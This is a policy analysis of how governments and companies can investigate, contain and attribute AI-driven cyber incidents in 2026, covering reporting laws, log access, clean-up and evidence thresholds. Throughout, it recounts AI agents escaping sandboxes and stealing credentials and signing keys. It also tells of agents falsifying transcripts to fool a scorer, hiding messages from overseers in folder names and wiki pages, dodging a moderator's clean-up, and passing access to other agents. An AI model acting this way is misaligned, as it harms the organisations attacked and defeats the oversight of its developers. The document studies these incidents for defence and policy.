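Most of what is publicly known about the incidents of 2026 came from companies that helped voluntarily, but a company that helps voluntarily decides what to hand over. The commitments that AI companies made at the White House in September 2026 are also voluntary, so they give investigators no legal right to logs. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet.

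Under the Stored Communications Act, the main US law on customers' data, investigators can send a company a preservation request without asking a judge, which makes this the obvious first step. But they have to tell the company what to preserve, which usually means naming an account, and a victim who has only a log of strange commands can't identify one.

The Act's emergency rule lets a company hand over messages immediately if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. An attack on a hospital might meet that test, but the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents stole code and credentials, probably would not have. However, the agents in that case belonged to OpenAI, so most of the relevant logs were the company's own records rather than a customer's messages, and OpenAI could have given them to the police immediately.

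Investigators who need data held in another country traditionally have their government ask that country's government for it, which often takes months. An agreement with the United States lets British police send orders for some data directly to American companies. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let prosecutors in one member state send orders directly to a service provider in another. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. The EU wrote these rules with email and cloud storage in mind, so it is unclear how many AI services they cover.

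Police have already obtained chatbot records by warrant. In October 2025 Forbes reported on what it called the first known US warrant for OpenAI user data. An undercover agent had chatted with the administrator of a child-abuse website, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account behind those prompts, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. Investigators had meanwhile identified their suspect from personal details he revealed in the chats. The case shows that a distinctive prompt can lead to an account, but the investigators knew which company to ask only because the suspect had mentioned ChatGPT.

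### What the reporting laws require

Three US states have passed nearly identical laws: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They apply to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to meet it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

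| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (with the code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Reportable event | "Critical safety incident" | Same | Same | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
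| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether the model was in internal use | Same | Date, reasons and short description | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model, available evidence and response, with a root-cause analysis later |
| Power to ask for more | No specific power | Can make rules requiring more information after an incident | Can see outside audit reports from 2028 | Can demand information and access to the model |
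| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
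3. Developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This very short list would exclude the attack on British schools and the Russian-speaking group's spying with Claude. If a thief copied a frontier model's parameters, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt.

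The EU code covers more. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach if its model led to the breach, even indirectly, or if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model did. That would include many attacks by customers. The signatory must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

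None of the four regimes requires a developer to attach its logs. The state reports do not even have to name the model. The EU report must name the model and describe the material that shows its involvement, so an investigator would at least know which records to ask for.

The states also differ in what happens after the report arrives. California's Office of Emergency Services must review it and may pass it to other agencies, but the law gives the office no specific power to demand the evidence behind it. New York is setting up an office within its financial regulator that can write additional reporting rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York and Illinois will also require large developers to name three contacts, the first of whom must deal with government enquiries. Having a named contact could save hours at the start of an incident.

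### How the EU has used its powers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has the strongest powers of the four authorities. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This was three weeks after its enforcement powers began and six weeks after Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems.

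Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This is good evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps, even when companies publish long reports.

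It is less clear that the AI Act required the companies to report these incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code sets a specific deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition does not list them as a separate category. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, while the code covers a model's entire lifecycle. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face case ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

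Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI has filed one serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. It filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Because companies can reasonably disagree about where the reporting threshold lies, investigators can't rely on receiving a report.

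### Did state law require a report on Hugging Face?

Arnold and Llerena say the three state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in July 2026, so the practical question is whether it applied. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The remaining kind, deception, has three conditions.

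**Did the agents use deceptive techniques to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring?** When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside review later found that agents had falsified some transcript entries, which makes the first condition easier to meet, though it still might not be met. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. Breaking out of a sandbox does defeat a control, but it doesn't necessarily involve deception.

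**Did the deception happen outside a test designed to elicit it?** Arnold and Llerena think it arguably did. The law's wording supports them, because it refers to a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill within a sandbox.

**Did it show a materially greater catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a theft of code and data is far less serious than 50 deaths. The best counterargument is that the law requires evidence of greater risk, not of catastrophic harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, and OpenAI's agents had just done both. But the law sets no baseline for measuring the increase, and almost any advance in hacking ability would raise the risk somewhat.

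Arnold and Llerena's cautious conclusion therefore holds up, although the case for a duty to report is stronger now than when they wrote. Their more general objection is even more convincing. A developer must establish deception and increased risk before it owes a report, but a government would want the report to help establish those same facts.

They would make more events reportable, including surprising behaviour and security failures that have not yet harmed anyone. Companies could send a simple notice first and the details after the emergency. Agencies would also get investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every question an incident will raise. Agencies would probably receive many trivial reports, but a short notice takes little time to write and an agency can ignore most of the trivial ones.

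### The reporting paradox

A duty to report harm caused by one's own model has little effect while nobody knows whose model caused it. For the first week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion, OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report.

Suppose that all four sets of rules had been in force and had covered the breach. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, which gives these deadlines:

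| Rules | Report due | Days after Hugging Face removed the agents |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 23 July | 10 |
| EU code, for a cyber breach | 25 July | 12 |
| California | 4 August | 22 |

OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, before any of the deadlines had passed. Shortening them to an hour would not have helped Hugging Face during the week it was looking for the culprit.

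The deception category is a partial exception, because a developer can discover that its model has deceived it without knowing of any victim. OpenAI found on 5 July that somebody or something had taken control of one of its internal servers. If it had recognised this as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July. Early reports of strange behaviour inside a company could therefore help more than fast reports of harm outside it. However, OpenAI's staff did not see the significance of the takeover, and a law can't ensure that staff recognise such an incident.

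The EU code goes a little further towards solving the paradox. It commits signatories to looking for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. A signatory following this rule should have noticed Hugging Face's 16 July announcement. But the code does not clearly require a signatory to check its own logs against every such announcement, which would have produced the match.

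### A duty to search when asked

A government could instead start from the victim's evidence and send all the large developers a few distinctive details, such as a stolen credential, a file name or a server name. Each developer would have to search its logs and answer within, say, 24 hours. None of the three state laws requires this. The AI Office can demand information, but its powers were not designed for overnight searches.

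This would probably have worked quickly in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face's records contained the name of OpenAI's internal server, which OpenAI would have recognised at once. If Hugging Face had noticed the name by 14 July and a government had circulated it that day, OpenAI could have learned of its role on 15 July instead of 20 July. The intrusion was already over, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

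The search would have to be narrow. Looking for one exact string is much easier than having software evaluate millions of transcripts, as Anthropic had to do when it didn't know what it was looking for. It also reveals less about other customers. A request to find "everyone who asked about breaking into a database" would expose students and security staff to suspicion, and US courts would probably treat it as a search of all those people. A request for the account that handled a particular stolen password is easier to defend.

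Some other limits would remain:

- A match on a leaked credential is not proof.
- Victims may not want to send live passwords to a dozen companies. They could send hashes, which let a company check for a match without revealing the password, but only if the company can pick out possible passwords in its logs and hash them the same way.
- A reply of "no match" does not clear a developer whose logs are incomplete or already deleted.

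The duty would still be worth having because it is the only legal route here that doesn't require someone to know beforehand which model was involved. A reasonable version would let developers answer only yes or no at first and require a warrant before they reveal a customer's identity or conversations.

### Retention, privacy and trade secrets

All of these routes fail if the log no longer exists. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted business customers' prompts and outputs after 30 days. A company that discovers a break-in five weeks late would miss much of the evidence, unless OpenAI's systems had already flagged the account.

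Signatories to the EU code must keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. This covers what a developer has gathered about a known incident, but not the ordinary logs that contain evidence of an undiscovered one. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's view is that early signs of an incident are often scattered, lost or overwritten before the provider learns of it, so providers need to track these signs continuously.

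Some business customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But if someone steals such a customer's access key, the provider may be able to show when and how much the thief used the model, but not for what purpose.

A copyright case shows how strong objections to longer retention can be. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence. OpenAI fought the order, arguing that it threatened users' privacy. The order excluded customers with zero-retention contracts, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A permanent requirement for every AI company would create an enormous store of confessions, medical worries and business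 plans that would attract hackers.

Developers could provide most of the benefit with less intrusion on privacy by keeping account details, times, model versions and network addresses for a year, but deleting ordinary conversations much sooner. They could keep full records only for flagged accounts and for agents that run commands on other computers. This would miss a criminal who chats with a model and types the commands by hand, but it would preserve evidence of attacks that use agents, the fastest-growing kind.

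Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse. Developers may reasonably worry that a transcript may reveal the design of a test or the abilities of an unreleased model, but all three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and California tells officials to consider trade secrets before sharing a report with other agencies. Illinois's rules for outside auditors also offer a precedent. A developer must let auditors see the unredacted documents they need, but can require them to read the documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. Government investigators could examine sensitive logs in the same way.

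Confidentiality rules can also be too strict. Arnold and Llerena criticise state rules that restrict the sharing of companies' internal risk assessments, because a state emergency agency may have nobody who can act on them. They add that the AI Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, which could give American investigators access to European findings.

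### When no developer has a log

If the attacker ran an open-weight model locally, a warrant served on DeepSeek or Meta would produce no prompts, however quickly the company complied. The reporting laws also help little, because the developer has no way to discover the incident and many open models fall below the states' size threshold.

Many attackers rent a computer to run the model, because larger models need expensive chips. The rental company normally has the customer's name, payment details and connection addresses, and the times when the machine was running. It doesn't usually record prompts, but the machine's disk may contain them, along with the model and the harness. Customers can delete a rented machine in seconds, so a preservation request to the rental company is more urgent than one to a developer. It is also easier to write, because the victim's log may already contain the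 machine's network address.

If a hosting company served the open model to the attacker, investigators can request that company's logs instead.

A seized laptop or server can provide more than a developer's log would. It may hold prompts, session histories, stolen files and commands that the attacker typed by hand. It may also hold the model's parameter files, which investigators can hash and compare with the hashes of published files. An exact match identifies the checkpoint far more reliably than any test of writing style. If the attacker has altered the model, the hashes will not match, but investigators can still use the parameters to trace the model it was derived from.

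Police first have to find the machine, which usually requires identifying a suspect some other way. They should then try to copy its working memory before switching it off, since the disk may be encrypted.

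## How can responders tell whether the threat persists?

An attack can continue after responders have stopped the model behind it, because stolen passwords, planted programs and published files still work without it. It can also be over before anyone knows which model was involved. Responders therefore have five separate questions to answer:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who usually has it |
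|---|---|---|
| Is the model still running? | Running jobs and recent requests for every copy of the model | Company or person running it |
| Can the operator still reach it? | Logins to the control page, and planted programs asking for orders | Host of the control server, and the victim |
| Does stolen access still work? | A list of exposed passwords and keys, with proof that each old one now fails | Victim, and every service that issued one |
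| Are harmful files or messages still in circulation? | Download records, and searches for copies | Websites and recipients |
| Can another model resume the work? | Notes, keys and tools that other agents could read, and fallback models in the harness settings | Developer, websites, or whoever has the attacker's files |

A lack of activity in the logs is good evidence that a threat has ended only if the attacker would otherwise be active. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a program that the agents planted on the company's servers requested new commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI. An hour without requests would mean about 720 were missed, so the program had probably stopped. But the agents also obtained passes that gave limited access to one of OpenAI's own servers and were valid for a year. Such a pass stays dangerous even if nobody uses it for months.

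### Why OpenAI's first clean-up failed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI cleaned up Artifactory, the package server that its agents had taken over. It removed a shared password from new jobs, blocked the routes the agents had used, and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Around midday, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. But agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

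The three failed attempts proved only that those particular requests no longer worked. The agents later found weaknesses that OpenAI did not know about and so had not blocked. They also set up a new message board, putting their messages in folder names instead of in files, so a responder who searched for the old kind of note would have found nothing.

The threat also persisted in the model itself. It was partly trained while the first message board and internet route existed, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents. Rebuilding a server doesn't change what a model has learned. A better check would have been to let the same model attack the rebuilt server on a closed network before the tests resumed. OpenAI now plans regular automated attacks on its own research systems, which could serve this purpose.

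### What the agents left on OpenAI's systems

On 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut the agents off, agents stole the signing key that OpenAI's package server uses to issue access passes. Anyone with that key can make themselves an administrator, so the threat to OpenAI was growing while the threat to Hugging Face was ending.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test run, using a different unreleased model, found the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging passes. The earlier agents had left these in a part of the server that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI points out that agents that can forge new passes don't need to keep a hidden program running on the server. Searching only for malware could therefore have missed the danger.

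The attack also continued while OpenAI was investigating it. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

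In the first hours of 20 July, responders:

- shut down six pods (groups of running programs) that the models had created;
- removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created;
- disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

Shutting down the pods stopped work in progress, and removing the accounts closed one route of access. Disabling the repositories cut off communication between the agents and hid notes that a later model could have used.

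These figures cover only what the responders found, and they may have missed some. Deleting 22 accounts also achieves little if an agent with the signing key can create more. OpenAI also started rebuilding the affected systems, restricted the research machines' network access and eventually removed the package server from that environment. With a full rebuild, responders don't have to find every leftover, as long as they don't copy one back in.

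One file the agents left behind could have caused harm without any agent returning to it. From 9 July, agents had replaced a trusted software package in the server's store with their own version, so the next job to request the trusted version could have run theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any job did. Responders had to know whether anything had already fetched the file, which deleting it would not have shown.

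### Finding every copy of the model

By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the parameters. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the intrusion, and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic.

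The report of 23 July was therefore incomplete, and it took six days to correct. OpenAI does not link the extra checkpoint to any attack, but a search of recent activity will miss a copy that is rarely used. A better method is to list every stored checkpoint and compare the list with the programs running on the company's chips. Access to the parameters also matters, because anyone who still has it can restart a stopped model. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations.

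It is also building tools that can stop tests across the company by type of agent or task. Under its new rules for monitoring models' reasoning, staff who receive an alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule on 19 July might have stopped the agents by about 12:35, before they read the 956 secrets. But staff would have had to know which test to pause, and they only connected the alert to the hacking test later.

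A year earlier, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) had already urged developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. It warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

### Files and accounts that outlast an agent

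The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI was online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems ran it in that time. Its hidden code sent one company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude then used them.

PyPI stopped new downloads from its registry by removing the package, but this couldn't undo the 15 installations or cancel the stolen credentials. Companies often keep their own copies of packages, so a copy can remain inside a company after PyPI deletes the original. To confirm that the threat was over, responders would need to identify all 15 systems, check what the code had sent from each, and replace any exposed credentials. The victims Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the break-ins, so stolen credentials may have kept working until then.

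In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one agent passed access to another. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which draws on the institute's technical report, describes a Mythos 5 agent that created 145 code repositories and four organisations on GitHub. The agent also put an access token for its account in a public note. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent did this so that other agents taking the same test could find the account, and it later left them written instructions.

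Agents in separate runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also recovered the token and used the account to sign up for outside services. If the institute had stopped only the first agent, or even every Anthropic model, Sol could still have used the account.

After stopping the runs, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left. Both parties' records matter in such a clean-up. AISI's transcripts show what its own agents did with the account, but anyone who found the public note could also have used the token, and GitHub was better placed to see whether anyone had.

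Leftover material can also matter outside hacking. OpenAI investigated a user who used ChatGPT to translate short texts from Russian into German, in messages that seemed to discuss the timing of social media posts and payments. The associated Telegram channel had 1,755 subscribers, and a website linked to the pro-Russian Pravda network regularly copied its posts word for word. Closing the user's ChatGPT account would not delete the posts or their copies, or stop someone from writing new ones by hand.

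### When the attacker can watch the clean-up

Responders who remove things one at a time can help an attacker who is watching. In May 2026, AI agents began using a neglected German programming wiki as a message board. Independent researchers cited by Fortune (2026) identified the agents as OpenAI's and attributed more than 15,000 edits to them. A volunteer moderator spent a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, according to Business Today (2026).

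The agents noticed that the moderator was working in alphabetical order and made backup pages with names starting with "ZZZ". Willison's timeline records no activity from 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had stopped the agents, and then a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. A moderator who declared the problem solved after a quiet week would have been wrong. The wiki was also not the only place to check. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered.

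Gryxa, a hacking toolkit built with AI's help, reacts automatically to a partial clean-up. The security company ReliaQuest found that if defenders remove only its visible remote-control program, a surviving part sends the victim's logs to the attacker, who can then follow the defenders' work. If the toolkit loses contact with the attacker's server, it tries to remove the victim's security software within about ten minutes.

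ReliaQuest recommends blocking the attacker's servers and then removing every part of the toolkit in a single pass. Responders should therefore find all the parts before they block anything, because the ten-minute window starts when they block the servers. They may have to act sooner if the attacker is doing serious damage, but they should then expect to miss something and search again.

### What a ban ends and what it only moves

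The right remedy depends on where the model and its harness run. In the table, a self-hosted agent is one whose harness runs on the operator's machine, wherever the model runs.

| Situation | Most direct remedy | What the attacker can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own account with a hosted model | The provider suspends the account and ends its sessions | Open another account or change provider |
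| Somebody else's stolen account | The owner replaces the key, and the provider ends open sessions | Use another stolen key |
| Open-weight model | The hosting or rental company, or the police, stop the machine running it | Start another copy elsewhere |
| Self-hosted agent | The victim blocks its access, and police seize the machine | Return from another address, or restore the harness from a backup |

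A ban ends a threat if the attacker can't replace the access they lose. OpenAI's research prototype was supposed to exist only on OpenAI's systems, so blocking access to every copy would stop anyone from using it again. An ordinary customer's access to a hosted model is much easier to replace. Banning the customer may end the attack if they need that model and have no other account, but it only delays a better-prepared attacker.

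Vehent argues that most celebrated disruptions of AI misuse since 2024 depended on a provider willing to cut the attacker off, which works only while the attacker chooses to be a customer. He reports that the operators who attacked South Korean financial companies used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash as their main model, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. Closing a Grok account would have removed one supporting model but left the main one running.

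Attackers also hijack AI models that other people have left exposed to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over such models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. An owner who secures one of these models protects their own computer but may push the attacker to someone else's. Permanently suspending the owner's account, as a provider might do with a criminal's, would punish a victim of the attack.

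Withdrawing a model or harness from download has a similar weakness, since it doesn't delete the copies people already have. The security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI, a harness, after hackers abused it, but independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Withdrawal can still stop official updates and make the tool harder for newcomers to find.

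Bans are still worth using, even when they only push the attacker to another model. An attacker who has to switch may end up with a less capable model and has to adjust the harness, which gives the victim time to replace passwords. However, once the account is closed, the provider can no longer see what the attacker is doing. If the provider's logs are the only way to identify other victims, it may be better to block the dangerous requests and warn those victims before closing the account. Delaying the ban is a bad idea if the provider can't reliably block the harm in the meantime.

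### Judging persistence before naming the model

A victim can often establish that its systems are safe without knowing which model attacked them. By 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model was involved, but it had closed the holes the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and checked its published software for tampering. According to noze, the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

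Hugging Face could test whether an old password still worked, whoever had stolen it, because the evidence was in its own systems. But it couldn't tell whether the agents were still running, would try again or were attacking somebody else. Responders needed OpenAI's records to answer those questions. Similarly, a bank that stops a payment to a voice-cloning fraudster has saved one customer's money but doesn't know whether the fraudster is already phoning another customer.

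Responders may need to find the machine or account more urgently than they need the model's name. If an attacker installed an unknown model on a victim's server, the victim can disconnect that server immediately. If the model is on a rented computer, the rental company can stop it without identifying the model. The name is essential when a provider has to find an account or when other copies may have the same fault. If a hospital's assistant starts recommending dangerous doses, the hospital can switch it off within minutes. But if the fault is in the model, nobody can warn the other hospitals that use it until somebody identifies the version.

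## How sure must a government be before it acts or names a model?

How sure a government must be depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. It can reasonably take minor, reversible steps on weak evidence, such as suspending an account for an afternoon, where a mistake would annoy a customer. It needs much stronger evidence before it accuses anybody in public, because accusing the wrong country of an attack could start a crisis.

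### Working out the threshold

Suppose officials put the probability that a model is responsible at p. If they act, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of acting wrongly. If they do nothing, it is p times the cost of failing to act. Acting is the better choice when

p > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

If a brief suspension does 1 unit of harm when it is wrong, and inaction does 9 when the model is responsible, the threshold for suspending is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a false public accusation does 9 units of harm and delay does 1, the threshold for accusing is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. Officials who are 50% sure, perhaps because of a single fingerprint match, should therefore suspend the account but not publicly accuse anyone.

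The rule leaves out the value of waiting for more evidence. At 95% confidence it favours the accusation, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. But if a two-day comparison of logs would settle the question, and the loss from the delay is only 0.2, officials should wait. During an active theft, waiting is usually the wrong choice. If officials are 50% sure, suspending the account now has an expected loss of 0.5. If the intruder could do 4 units of damage during the two days, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2.

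The rule also treats each incident separately, although other attackers are watching how governments respond. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and can't be certain which one struck. It finds that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence. In an invented example, a government retaliates only when it is at least 85% sure who attacked, and it is now 90% sure. One more test would raise its confidence to 100% half the time and lower it to 80% the other half, in which case it wouldn't retaliate. With the test, the government is less likely to punish an innocent suspect, but a guilty attacker escapes 44% of the time and so has less reason to hold back.

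This matters for sanctions, which are partly meant to deter. It matters much less for runaway agents, since no one chose to attack.

### Applying the rule to each action

The table gives rough thresholds for a serious, ongoing intrusion. The costs are illustrative judgments and would differ in another incident.

| Action | Harm if officials are wrong | Cost of acting wrongly : cost of failing to act | Threshold | What officials must believe |
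|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning to possible victims | Staff waste some hours | 1 : 49 | 2% | These organisations may be targets |
| Request to search logs for one distinctive detail | A developer wastes some hours | 1 : 19 | 5% | This developer may hold a match |
| Brief account suspension | A customer loses service | 1 : 9 | 10% | This account is taking part |
| Withdrawal of a hosted model | Every customer loses service | 3 : 2 | 60% | The model will cause more harm if it stays available |
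| Public naming | An innocent party loses trust or business, or faces retaliation | 9 : 1 | 90% | The named party did what the statement alleges |
| Sanctions | The same, with legal and diplomatic damage | 19 : 1 | 95% | This person or organisation was responsible |

Officials can send the same log request to a dozen developers, even if they expect at least eleven to find nothing. They can also send a private warning without suspecting any particular model.

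The threshold for suspending an account depends on what else the account does. If a hospital checks prescriptions through it, a wrong suspension might also do 9 units of harm, as much as wrongly leaving the account active, which raises the threshold to 50%. The provider may be able to reduce the harm by blocking only the suspicious requests.

Withdrawing a model makes sense when the model has a dangerous fault, but not merely because one criminal used it. Officials can often test for a fault directly, so they may quickly become 60% sure. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The AI Attack Was American but the Defense Was Chinese*, a critical opinion piece, says that the US administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 over a supposed jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. Blocking a model affects every customer, so officials should first ask whether a narrower fix would work.

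Sanctions require evidence about people. If a government is 99% sure which model wrote the attack code but only 40% sure who was using it, its confidence for the purpose of sanctions is 40%.

Baliga and colleagues describe a serious misidentification from 1998. The US Defense Department discovered intruders in military computers while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

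### If the Hugging Face intruder had been Chinese

Schneier predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion had come from a Chinese company. He doesn't argue the point at length, but such a crisis might have started with the server name in Hugging Face's records. If that name had belonged to a Chinese company, espionage would have been the obvious explanation for the theft.

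American officials could then have been almost certain which company ran the agents and completely wrong about why they attacked. The best evidence that no human had ordered the intrusion was in OpenAI's transcripts. A Chinese company might have refused to share such transcripts with a foreign government, and if it had shared them, American officials might have suspected that it had edited them. A quick admission could have calmed things down, but OpenAI only learned of its own role by comparing records with its victim, and a Chinese company might not have done that in time.

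Schneier also asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. His question is fair because governments are more likely to accept that an attack was an accident when a company from their own country is responsible.

Chinese experts have similar worries. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) warns that rival powers could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports another Chinese expert's warning that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

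### Lee's argument about Chinese models

Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI look for criminal use of their models and publish some of what they find, but the companies behind Chinese models do not report such incidents. When hackers switch to Chinese models, investigators lose this source of evidence.

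Lee's main examples concern Taiwan. In early July 2026, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems over four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which analysed the attack, could not determine which model the agents used. Lee also cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing work to DeepSeek and other open models.

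Governments do lose provider reports. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) makes the same point about a campaign in which Chinese hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic caught the campaign only because it happened on Anthropic's own platform. But much of the problem comes from open weights, regardless of the developer's country.

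Investigators can also identify attackers without the developer's help. TeamT5 linked the groups to the Chinese state even though they were using DeepSeek. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized web domains used by a Chinese contractor group whose scanning system, QScan, predated AI agents. Agents also have to send their traffic from somewhere, so evidence from network infrastructure will not disappear. Lee's argument therefore suggests that investigators are losing one important source of evidence, but it does not show that Chinese attacks have become untraceable.

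### Why a model's nationality is weak evidence

Hackers choose models for their price, ability and weak guardrails. TeamT5's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", which would attract a criminal from any country. Chinese hackers also use American models. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Chinese operators used both Claude Code and DeepSeek in a campaign that the security firm Hunt.io discovered in June 2026. Defenders also use models from different countries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to respond to an attack by American ones.

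A calculation with invented figures shows how little the model adds. Suppose investigators start with a 20% suspicion that a Chinese state group carried out an attack. Such groups use DeepSeek in 60% of their attacks, and everyone else uses it in 30%. If the attacker used DeepSeek, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 33%

That is enough to justify asking China a private question, but nowhere near enough for sanctions.

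Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), which covers TeamT5's findings, is good evidence that Chinese groups use the model. To judge how strongly DeepSeek's use in an attack suggests a Chinese group, investigators would also need to know how often other attackers use it.

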